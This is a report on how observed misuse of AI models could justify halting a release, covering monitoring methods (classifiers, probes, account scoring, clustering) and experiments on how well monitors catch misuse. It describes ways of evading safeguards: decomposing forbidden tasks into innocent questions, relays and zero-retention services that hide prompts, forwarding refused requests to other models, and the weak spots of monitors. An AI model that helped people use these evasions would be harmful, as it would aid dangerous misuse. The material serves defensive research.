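# What evidence of real-world misuse should be enough to halt a planned AI release?

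## The release decision and what a developer can see

Companies that build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seldom release everything they have at once. They release a smaller model while they finish a stronger one, or give a strong model to a few approved customers before offering it to the public. One purpose of this practice, called staged release, is to leave time to watch for misuse. Misuse means people or groups using a model to cause harm or break the law, as distinct from harm the model causes on its own. In 2019, OpenAI gave the need for time to watch for misuse as a reason for releasing progressively larger versions of its text generator GPT-2.

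A developer deciding on a release already has a model in use and plans to release a stronger one or widen access to the same one. In principle, how people use the current model informs that decision. The developer can also commit itself by announcing a reversal condition, a circumstance in which it would cancel, delay or undo the release.

Developers have little time to learn how one version of a model is misused before the next arrives. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that the company considers capable enough to need special treatment. Claude Fable 5, which any customer can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, joined the list on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. Version 5.1 of both followed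 on August 31 and version 5.2 on November 9. That left 83 days, and then 70, to discover misuse of one version before the next arrived.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about malicious use into three categories: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Evidence of plausibility is a demonstration that a model can do the harmful thing even once. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, with instructions for making them. Policymakers took notice, although the exercise didn't test whether the students would have done as well with Google. Evidence of performance measures how well, how reliably and how cheaply a model does the job compared with the alternatives. The researchers Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written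 by people and some by a language model, and the offices answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This gave reason to think that a language model could be used to fake a wave of constituent opinion, but the experiment didn't show whether anyone wanted to do so.

Observed misuse is evidence of what people have actually done. Goldstein and Sastry propose that investigators establish what the misuse consisted of, who was behind it, how often it happened and how serious it was. Tests cannot supply this information, because testers have to guess what an adversary wants, and they sometimes guess badly. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that mattered turned out to be criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*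 (2026), the company's September account of operations it had investigated and disrupted, says that biology evaluations reveal a capability but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use it to develop a weapon.

Evidence from observed use comes late because the model has to be released, somebody has to try something, and somebody else has to notice, connect the pieces and decide to tell the public. Anthropic's September account covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fable 5.1 was already on sale, but apart from one case of illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), all of the activity ran on the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable may be nearly absent because of its safeguards, because investigators had less than three months of its traffic to search, or both.

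A deeper difficulty is what Goldstein and Sastry call projection. People who ignored the current model may take up the next one because it is good enough to be useful. A weak model may therefore have a clean record only because it is weak, and the next release may be stronger. Waiting for observed misuse also means waiting for victims, who may have had no say in the release. Anthropic strongly restricted biological questions to Fable 5 without waiting for misuse, once its tests could no longer give the assurance they had given for older models.

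### Uplift and marginal risk

Suppose a hardware shop is deciding whether to stock a bolt cutter. A thief who needs ten minutes to cut a bicycle lock with a hacksaw needs ten seconds with the cutter. That difference is uplift, or how much more a person can do with the tool than with the other means at hand. Marginal risk is the number of extra bicycles that will be stolen in the town because this shop sells the cutter. If the shop across the street already sells the same one, the uplift over a hacksaw is the same, but the marginal risk may be close to zero.

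*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of marginal risk to models that anyone can download. Their marginal risk is how much they add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models and older technology such as web search. The paper found that most earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, from scams to bioweapons, had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5 percent increase in a common harm is far worse than a 5 percent increase in a rare one.

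The release decision then depends on the baseline against which the developer judges the new model's risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several in use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They found that at least six of thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. One argument for this comparison is that if a rival already offers the same capability with weaker safeguards, one company's restraint may protect hardly anyone. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely verify a rival's capabilities or safeguards. They also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

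*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If misuse of the current model produces 100 victims a month and the next model would raise that to 110, the next model accounts for 110 victims against the first baseline but only 10 against the second. If the current model were harmless, the figure would be 110 against both. In a staged release, a baseline that includes existing AI therefore makes the next model look better when the current one is heavily misused. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let absolute risk rise undetected. A reversal condition based on marginal risk is nearly meaningless unless it names the baseline.

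### What each form of access reveals

Whether a developer ever learns of misuse depends heavily on how the model reached the person misusing it.

| Form of access | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | The account, the prompts and the answers | Yes |
| Programming interface (API) | The customer's account and its software's requests, seldom the people behind them | Yes, by blocking the account or key |
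| Cloud partner | Sometimes little, because the partner may hold the records | Yes, with the partner's help |
| Zero data retention | Each request as it passes through automatic filters, with no stored record | Yes, but with less to investigate |
| Reseller relay | The relay's accounts, with many people's requests mixed together | Only account by account, and new accounts appear |
| Open weights | Nothing by default | No |

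The developer's own app gives it the fullest view of how people use its models, but storing a conversation doesn't mean that anyone reads it. Anthropic says that, for its covered models, staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automatic system has flagged it, and most of the data is deleted after 30 days.

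An API lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer can monitor and limit that traffic and block a user at any time. But the developer often lacks context. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, where they talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companionship product, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any exchange. Theft of API keys, the passwords programs use to identify themselves, hides misuse in a different way. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political targets entirely on stolen keys, so the traffic blended with that of the rightful owners.

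Many businesses rent models from a cloud company rather than from the developer. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stores all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days by default and may have people review what the filters flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS does not share the stored material with the companies that made the models. Microsoft lets customers with highly confidential data apply for an exemption from storage and human review, and it may cut off a customer for severe or recurring abuse. Anthropic also sells a version of its own platform through AWS and handles the stored data for that version itself, so knowing which cloud a customer uses is not enough to tell who holds the data.

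Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no copy of prompts or answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that the existing checks assess each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. For this reason, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its covered models from June 2026. Many customers in regulated industries found that difficult to accept, and the company has since let eligible ones return to zero retention while it builds a substitute for the 30-day requirement.

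Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes that substitute. The records sit in the customer's own cloud account, automatic systems search them for patterns, and the warnings go to the customer. OpenAI is testing a comparable system from which it would receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank whose credentials somebody has stolen. It works much less well when the customer is dishonest, because the warnings then go to the culprit, although real-time filters still run. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw the temporary return to zero retention "in response to misuse". This is a kind of reversal condition, but Anthropic doesn't indicate how much misuse would trigger it.

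Reseller relays are middleman services that pass many people's requests to a model through accounts in other names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the demand to high prices and regional restrictions. Much of it comes from researchers and students, so much of the traffic is probably harmless. Most developers forbid the practice anyway, and *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) found that 50 of 62 services restricted redistribution in their terms. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's software sends a request to the relay, which decrypts it and forwards it over a second connection. The relay's operator can read the request, change it or send it to another model.

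To the developer, the relay looks like many separate customers, but the accounts are fake. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic to make detection harder. Bans do not last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide their content, and its operator returned within days of the ban.

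Relays also make outside evidence less reliable. Wu and colleagues compared the answers of 20 relays with those of the official models and flagged differences at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. They could not tell which model had answered, and altered settings might explain some of the differences. Still, a criminal who tells the police he used Claude may be mistaken if he bought access from a reseller.

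With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can run it on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers do not observe such use by default and cannot revoke copies that people already have. Companies that host the model for others may agree to some monitoring, and Solaiman and colleagues mention removal from hosting sites as a way to reduce the model's reach. Otherwise, journalists and investigators have to find misuse by reading criminal forums, leaked chats and similar sources. A reversal condition for open weights can therefore only stop the next release.

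### From a ban to a withdrawal

The routine response to misuse is to ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the safeguards, which is how Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the work of the company's investigators. A developer can also tighten a classifier (the automatic filter that labels a request or answer as allowed or suspect), switch off a feature for everybody, or end a privilege such as zero data retention. It can move a capability into trusted access, which is limited to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic now considers this the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because a filter cannot reliably distinguish a drug designer from a toxin designer. The remaining steps are to delay or cancel the next model, or to withdraw the current one.

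Banning a customer is less drastic than cancelling a release and requires only facts about that customer, while cancelling requires a judgment about a model the public has never used. The same case can be used to argue for or against a release. Anthropic found a researcher abroad who spent weeks with Claude planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Supporters of the next release can cite this as proof that the filters work, while opponents can answer that a capable person wanted this help badly enough to evade the regional ban and settle for a weak model. The supporters' argument depends on the next model's filters working equally well, and this case provides no evidence on whether they will.

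Anyone basing a release decision on misuse needs to know what share of it the developer or anyone else detects, given how much passes through relays, zero-retention accounts and downloaded models. Months without a known case could mean either that few people attempted misuse or that few could detect it, and these explanations call for opposite decisions. They also need to decide how much confirmed misuse, and how serious, would be enough to stop a release that the developer has strong commercial reasons to make.

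## How developers monitor use of their models

Large AI companies run automatic checks that use little compute on nearly all of their traffic, and checks that use more compute on the part that looks suspicious. Human investigators study the tiny fraction that remains. Some checks use only a single request, while others also use the account's history or the payment card behind it. When a developer decides on a release, it knows about the misuse its investigators have found through this process and whatever outsiders have reported.

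### Classifiers on single requests

A classifier scores how likely a request, an answer or both are to be harmful. When the score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer, or let it through and flag it for later review. Many classifiers are themselves language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design in which engineers attach the user's message to a fixed set of instructions, give both to a model such as Google's Gemini, and use its output as the classification.

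Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, point out that a monitor of this kind can hold back an answer, or an action the main model is about to take with a software tool, until it has finished checking. However, using a second model as capable as the first to read everything could double the cost. Specially trained classifiers cost less. Those in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

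To detect child abuse images, OpenAI also uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity (OpenAI, 2025). These lists catch only images that somebody has already found, but OpenAI runs a classifier as well.

Classifiers work best on requests that are obviously harmful and have much more trouble when the harm depends on facts outside the text. For example, a request for a script that scans a network for unpatched machines could be legitimate or misuse, depending on who owns the network. Alfano and colleagues treat writing a patch as always harmless and spreading a worm as always harmful, but a network scan is harmful only when its purpose is. Anthropic faced the same problem in biology. It built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so two researchers who were redesigning toxins and venoms, in projects framed mostly as drug research,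 worked largely unimpeded.

### Probes of the model's internal activity

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it transforms many times on the way to an answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. The model has already computed the activations, so the only added computation is running the probe, which Kramár and colleagues estimate takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to ask a language model.

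In the simplest probe, engineers choose a list of weights $w$. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

They find the weights by running harmful and harmless examples through the model and adjusting $w$ until the scores of the two groups separate.

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly on long inputs. If 50 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score +4 each and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.98, so a probe that flags anything above zero misses the prompt. Using the highest single score would catch it, but then one odd token could set off an alarm. One of Google's probes instead takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

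Kramár and colleagues also combine the two methods in a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows anything the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags anything above the upper threshold, and sends the cases in between to a language model. These came to about 8 percent in one of their setups. Google now runs probes in the public version of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which a probe decides which exchanges go to a second classifier and the system averages the two scores.

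A probe can score every token as it arrives, so its score can fall when the model refuses a harmful request and rise again if the model later starts to help. The company running the model can place the probe directly in the path of the answer, where it can stop the next word, or run it alongside, where it adds no delay. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that offers both options. If the probe is in the path and doesn't respond in time, the company has to choose between sending the answer unchecked and withholding it from a customer who may be innocent.

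Probes do poorly on material unlike their training examples, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The training labels are another weakness. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide conversations into chunks and judge each one through a fixed series of policy questions. A chunk received a label only if every plausible path through the questions led to the same verdict. The probe therefore learned little from the ambiguous cases that experts would argue about.

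### Accounts and groups of accounts

Someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking requests may never trigger a check on any single request. Developers therefore also analyze each account's activity over time, searching its stored prompts, answers and earlier flags for suspicious combinations and repetition.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic scores accounts involved in hacking from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three factors: how threatening the person appears, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, which would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had not yet attacked anyone, even though monitoring is meant to find such people early.

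Heavy or varied use was a poor guide to how dangerous an account was. The most dangerous operation in the data, a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 hacking techniques from a standard catalog, but several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect that kind of automation.

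The same analysis can connect accounts. Some propaganda teams pasted nearly identical instruction files into hundreds of sessions, and one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Developers can search for similar repetition elsewhere. But a link between accounts doesn't prove that all of them were misused. Of nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a group building software for attack drones, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Reseller relays further complicate the analysis because they can also spread one person's work over many accounts.

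### Summaries and clusters

The methods described so far mostly look for things that someone has already thought of. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find things nobody has thought to look for, while limiting what its staff read. *Clio* (2024) describes how the software groups conversations using a short description of each, such as the task the user asked for. It converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and then groups nearby descriptions with an algorithm called k-means.

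A language model reads samples from each group of conversations and writes a title and summary that leave out private information. Staff browse the titles and send worrying groups for investigation. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

Clustering is good at revealing common kinds of misuse but much worse at finding a lone attacker, whose conversations may be placed in a large group called something like "help with Python scripts." The summary can also repeat a user's false cover story, since the summarizing model has access only to the conversation.

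Anthropic's investigators later used Clio and hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. Anthropic describes this intelligence work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses.

Telling a model to leave out private details doesn't guarantee that it will. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for leaks in summaries of this kind, and *Urania* (2025) replaces the instruction with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its basic form, the guarantee concerns any two collections of conversations, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single conversation. For a summarizing procedure $M$ and any set of possible reports $S$, it requires that

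$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including one more conversation can raise the chance of any given report by at most about 11 percent, so nobody can learn much about a particular conversation from the report.

The guarantee protects an attacker's conversation as well as everyone else's. A report that reliably exposed one dangerous conversation would violate the guarantee, because the report would not have appeared without that conversation. A developer could still use such a system to learn that a type of misuse has become common, which matters for a release decision, but would need other means to find the people responsible.

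### Payment, network and identity signals

Developers can look for signs of misuse outside what users type by comparing email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and the internet addresses people log in from. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the account had a randomly generated email address and logged in through proxies (intermediary servers that hide a user's location) that it shared with a group of accounts the company had already banned. The account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen customers.

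A developer that keeps no prompts can still use account details, billing information and usage statistics. OpenAI treats these as separate from customer content, and zero data retention covers only the content.

Account signals, such as payment details, often show that accounts belong together or that a user is hiding a location. They reveal little about the user's purpose, since plenty of people use privacy services for innocent reasons. They are even less reliable when credentials are stolen, because the payment details then belong to the victim. Anthropic banned the researchers in its two toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, which is far easier to establish than what they meant to do with the toxins.

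### Tips, log searches and shared leads

Developers sometimes first learn of misuse from outsiders. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda in the Central African Republic. Anthropic checked the tip against its own records, removed the account, and built automatic detection for similar behavior.

Developers can also search stored logs without a tip about a particular person. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have been used for harm. Anthropic had to look across many requests to see how many such groups were using Claude.

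Developers can search only the logs they still have. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but a journalist may need months to trace an operation. By then, OpenAI may have deleted the early prompts, unless an automatic system flagged them or OpenAI had another reason to keep them.

Companies also exchange leads, because one might see an operation's malware and another its phishing emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic shares web domains, network addresses and descriptions of methods with other developers and governments so that they can search their own records. Such leads become outdated when operators change their infrastructure, and the recipient still has to establish whether a matching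 account belongs to the same people.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic divides its investigators' work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. One case from May 2026 shows what they involve.

In one case, a biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

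Investigators traced the request to the reseller platform for life scientists. The platform's operator was later banned but returned within days. Many of its users were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Users' prompts passed through a zero-retention service, but the platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through accounts outside that service. They used those accounts to discuss academic customers who disliked being blocked and to build a feature that passed refused requests to a competitor's model. The investigators seem to have learned a good deal because the developers were careless about which accounts they used.

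Anthropic identified the kinds of institutions involved but has not published their names, and it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies.

Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform again, using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers still reached Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic continues to ban accounts it can link to the group and uses what it learns to update its detection systems. But the platform now sends biology requests to more permissive models, so Anthropic's classifier has fewer chances to raise the kind of flag that started the investigation.

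### Why most flags are wrong

That investigation started from a correct flag. Most flags, even from a very good monitor, are probably mistaken because malicious users are rare.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95 percent of the malicious accounts (the detection rate) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones (the false-positive rate).

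| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor catches 95 malicious accounts and flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 0.94 percent of its flags (95 out of 10,095) are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one in every 105,000 innocent accounts.

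The calculation understates how many innocent accounts would be flagged because it applies the false-flag rate only once per account. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its systems to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and those systems judge individual exchanges. If each request from an innocent user had a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, independently of the others, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. If everyone sent 100 requests, roughly 950,000 innocent accounts would be flagged. The real number would be lower, since false flags tend to fall on the same people, such as security professionals who regularly discuss attacks.

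A second automatic check can reduce the number of innocent accounts that investigators must review. If it had the same 95 percent detection rate and 0.1 percent false-positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 90 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones would remain. But a chemistry teacher who looks suspicious to the first check will often look suspicious to the second. If the second check also flagged a fifth of the innocent accounts flagged by the first, investigators would face about 2,000 innocent accounts and 90 malicious ones, so only about one in 23 would be malicious.

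Someone then has to review the flags. At half an hour each, the original 10,095 would take one person about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work. Half an hour is enough to dismiss a novelist writing about a poisoning, but it wouldn't have been enough for the chikungunya case, where the investigators had to know something about the institute and follow a chain of accounts. An automatic system can block a doubtful answer with little harm, since an innocent user can rephrase or complain. Banning a business or giving someone's name to the police requires much better evidence.

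Human investigation therefore limits how many cases a company can confirm. If the company raises the threshold for flagging accounts, investigators have fewer to review, but more malicious accounts are missed. If it hires more investigators, the number of confirmed cases will probably rise even if misuse does not. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking, chosen because investigators had recorded enough detail about them. They say better detection may explain part of the growth they found in higher-risk activity. Using a count of confirmed cases as evidence for or against a release requires knowing how many investigators the company had.

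### Privacy and zero data retention

The base-rate example also shows how much monitoring can intrude on privacy. If staff read the conversations behind every flag, they read those of about 105 innocent users for each malicious user.

Anthropic restricts who can open stored conversations from its covered models and records each access in a log that its reviewers cannot alter. Users of consumer apps have less say than large businesses. Anthropic was already keeping consumers' conversations when it imposed the 30-day rule on companies, and its privacy policy allows it to use flagged conversations to improve its detection of misuse.

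Anthropic keeps the data to connect exchanges across sessions and accounts. It argues that this also protects customers, since a company whose credentials have been stolen may not notice until somebody spots the unusual traffic.

Businesses have good reasons to object to AI companies storing their prompts. Lawyers have to protect privileged documents, and banks hold information that could move markets. Rules in these industries often restrict who may see such material, whatever an AI company promises about its own reviewers. Stored prompts could also be stolen. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that Anthropic's rule overrode zero-retention agreements corporate customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. OpenAI made the same objection when it promised to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models.

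Both companies are building pattern-searching systems to ease this conflict. In OpenAI's version, the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such designs can improve safety and privacy together. They rely on confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it, and on remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software the computer is running. Tetali lists appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems. If OpenAI's staff cannot read a flagged conversation, they cannot easily tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the customer shares it. Honest customers will often agree to do so, but dishonest ones have good reason to refuse.

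Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse for manual review, since the law requires it to report them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to a legitimate business whose employee misuses the model but also gives a criminal customer time to leave.

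The argument for privacy is strongest when the customer is a known institution that supervises its own staff, and much weaker when the customer is an intermediary, because everyone who uses the model through the intermediary gets the same protection. The virologists' platform did not have to persuade Anthropic that it deserved zero retention, because it could use a service that already had it.

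## Experiments on catching hidden misuse and measuring uplift

A developer cannot work out from its own traffic how much misuse its monitors miss, because it never learns about those cases. Researchers therefore produce harmful requests themselves, mix them with harmless ones, and count how many of the harmful ones a monitor catches. To find out how much damage a model could help people do, other researchers give the model to some volunteers and only ordinary tools to the rest, then compare the results.

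### Harmful tasks split into harmless questions

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether monitors can catch someone who never asks for anything openly harmful. The imagined attacker has a weak model that will answer anything, like many downloadable models, and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker breaks a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, puts them to the strong model, and has the weak model combine the answers.

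Existing tests were little use for studying this. Weak models already did well on some of them, so an attacker had nothing to gain from a strong one. Other tests had questions so mild that models rarely refused them. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in one leading set. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that Claude refused and that weaker models got wrong in at least four of five attempts. To establish the right answers, they required agreement among several strong models that were willing to respond. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

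With questions like these, the researchers could measure uplift as a difference:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share of the tasks $T$ that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly, it answered only 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly, mostly because it refused the rest. An attacker who split the questions up got 50.6 percent right. Guessing accounts for part of that score, because the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model alone did about as well as chance.

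The researchers measured how well monitors detected the attack using AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A small safety filter that read one question at a time scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the same attack raised that to 0.76. The researchers then added a memory of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions, which the monitor judged together. This raised the small filter's score only to 0.79, but it raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86.

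An AUC summarizes a monitor's performance across every possible threshold, so a developer cannot tell from a score of 0.86 how many innocent users the monitor would flag. Brown and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rose significantly for every classifier they tried when harmful questions made up a small part of an attacker's traffic. They conclude that monitors with a memory are promising, but that attackers still have a considerable advantage.

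The test favored the monitors in some ways. The researchers trained them on the same attack they would face, and assumed that a developer could trace every question to one user, which relays and fake accounts make difficult. But the test was also harder than real life in one way, because even the harmless questions came from a collection about hazardous knowledge, which most real users never ask about.

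### Memory across sessions and accounts

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) built a monitor around lists of the components that particular attacks require. Phishing, for example, needs a fake login page and an email to lure the victim. The monitor records which components each user has obtained over many sessions and flags anyone who has collected enough of them. The researchers used 336 scenarios to compare it with a monitor that judged each session separately.

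In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) spread hacking tasks over several accounts. Their monitor groups similar conversations from different users and sends the suspicious groups to a language model. They hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests.

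| Test | Caught by a monitor without memory | Caught by a monitor with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman: one user, many sessions | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues: several accounts, 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | 75.0%, with 2.72% of harmless conversations refused | 81.1–87.2%, with 2.35–3.09% refused |
| The same, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 55%, with 1.47% refused | 65.8%, with 1.47% refused |

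Memory helped in every comparison, but the better monitors still missed between about 13 and 34 percent of the attacks. They also refused many harmless conversations. If 272 harmful conversations are hidden among 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent means about 400 wrongful refusals. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks than one in a hundred, and the monitor's performance had already dropped between the 10-to-1 and 100-to-1 tests. Isak and Dressman's session-by-session monitor was right 96.2 percent of the time when it raised a flag, but that figure would also be much lower in real traffic.

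These monitors also depend on what their designers expected. Isak and Dressman's can find only attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance, and they assumed an attacker who uses one account and doesn't adapt. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested theirs against people who did adapt. For two months, six testers who could see the monitor's scores and groupings attacked successive versions, and the researchers fixed weaknesses the testers found. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of refusing), because people reuse them across accounts. They still expect that a determined attacker could hide evidence and complete part of a task.

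Researchers disagree about which kind of memory works best for monitors. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a monitor that judged sessions separately and one that read the complete log both detected far fewer attacks once the attacks were rewritten to be harder to spot. Only a monitor with a small memory of the most surprising messages kept its detection rate. Isak and Dressman tried a similar design, and one countermeasure cut its detection rate from 59 to 43 percent.

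### One monitor, several detection rates

Alfano and colleagues built a probe to detect hacking misuse of Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe is among the newest monitors with published error rates. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 percent of a sample of harmless transcripts and kept that threshold for every later test. On transcripts similar to its training material, the probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless transcripts. By comparison, a general-purpose language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent of the harmful passages.

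On single requests from a different benchmark, the same probe caught only 78.7 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 5.73 percent of the harmless ones. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 0.56 percent. A detection rate therefore depends on the test cases as well as the monitor, and a developer who quotes 93.1 percent to justify a release has to explain why real attacks would resemble the cases behind that figure. The scoring also left out ambiguous passages that had received no label, so the figure covers only relatively clear cases.

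Alfano and colleagues then replayed recorded attacks that had already beaten Beam's other safeguards. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behavior in the test, the probe still missed at least one successful attack. The automated attacker developed its methods without feedback from the probe, so people who could see their attempts fail and try again might do better.

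A monitor can do well on one kind of misuse and little better than chance on another, so testing it on only one kind can miss a serious weakness. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitoring arrangements on about 6,200 artificial transcripts. One arrangement scored an AUC of 0.96 on tasks that a user had split into harmless-looking steps. On tasks where an outsider had planted a malicious instruction in material the model read, such as an email, it scored 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

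When Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, most arrangements caught between 78 and 96 percent of the split tasks. That rate of false alarms would flag about a million innocent people among the 10 million accounts in the earlier example. The first flag fell between the model's first harmful act and the completion of the task in only 14 to 50 percent of cases. Most of the rest came too early, sometimes before anything harmful had happened. The researchers warn that good scores on their benchmark suggest a monitor would catch unintentional violations but do not show how well it would catch a deliberate adversary.

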